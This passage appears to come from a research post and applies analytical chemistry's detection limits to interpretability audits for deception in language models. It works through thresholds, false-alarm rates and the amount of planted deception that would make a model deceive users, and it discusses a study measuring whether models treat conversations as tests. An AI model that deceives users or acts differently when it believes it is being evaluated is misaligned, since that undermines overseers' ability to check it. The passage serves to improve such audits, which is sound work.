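When a chemist finds no trace of a substance, the report usually gives a detection limit, the smallest amount the method would reliably have found. The chemist estimates this limit by measuring blanks (samples without the substance) and then samples with known small amounts of it.

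Suppose the coefficient for deception averages 0.1 on texts without deception, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the readings follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 0.43 gives false alarms on 5% of these texts. If each unit of deception adds 1 to the reading and the noise stays the same, the audit detects 0.66 units 95% of the time. When a reading falls below the threshold, the auditor can report "less than 0.66 units" instead of "absent". If half of the signal is assigned to other features or the residual, the limit doubles to 1.32 units.

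To judge safety from the limit, the auditor has to compare it with the amount that changes the model's behaviour. If planting 0.5 units is enough to make the model deceive users, an audit with a limit of 0.66 can't rule out a dangerous amount.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used ordinary coding transcripts as blanks, which is a step towards such a limit. Only 2 of the 50 were flagged, but with so few transcripts the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 14%, so evaluations flagged at rates only slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. They also warn that their measure is not calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model treats one conversation in five as a test.
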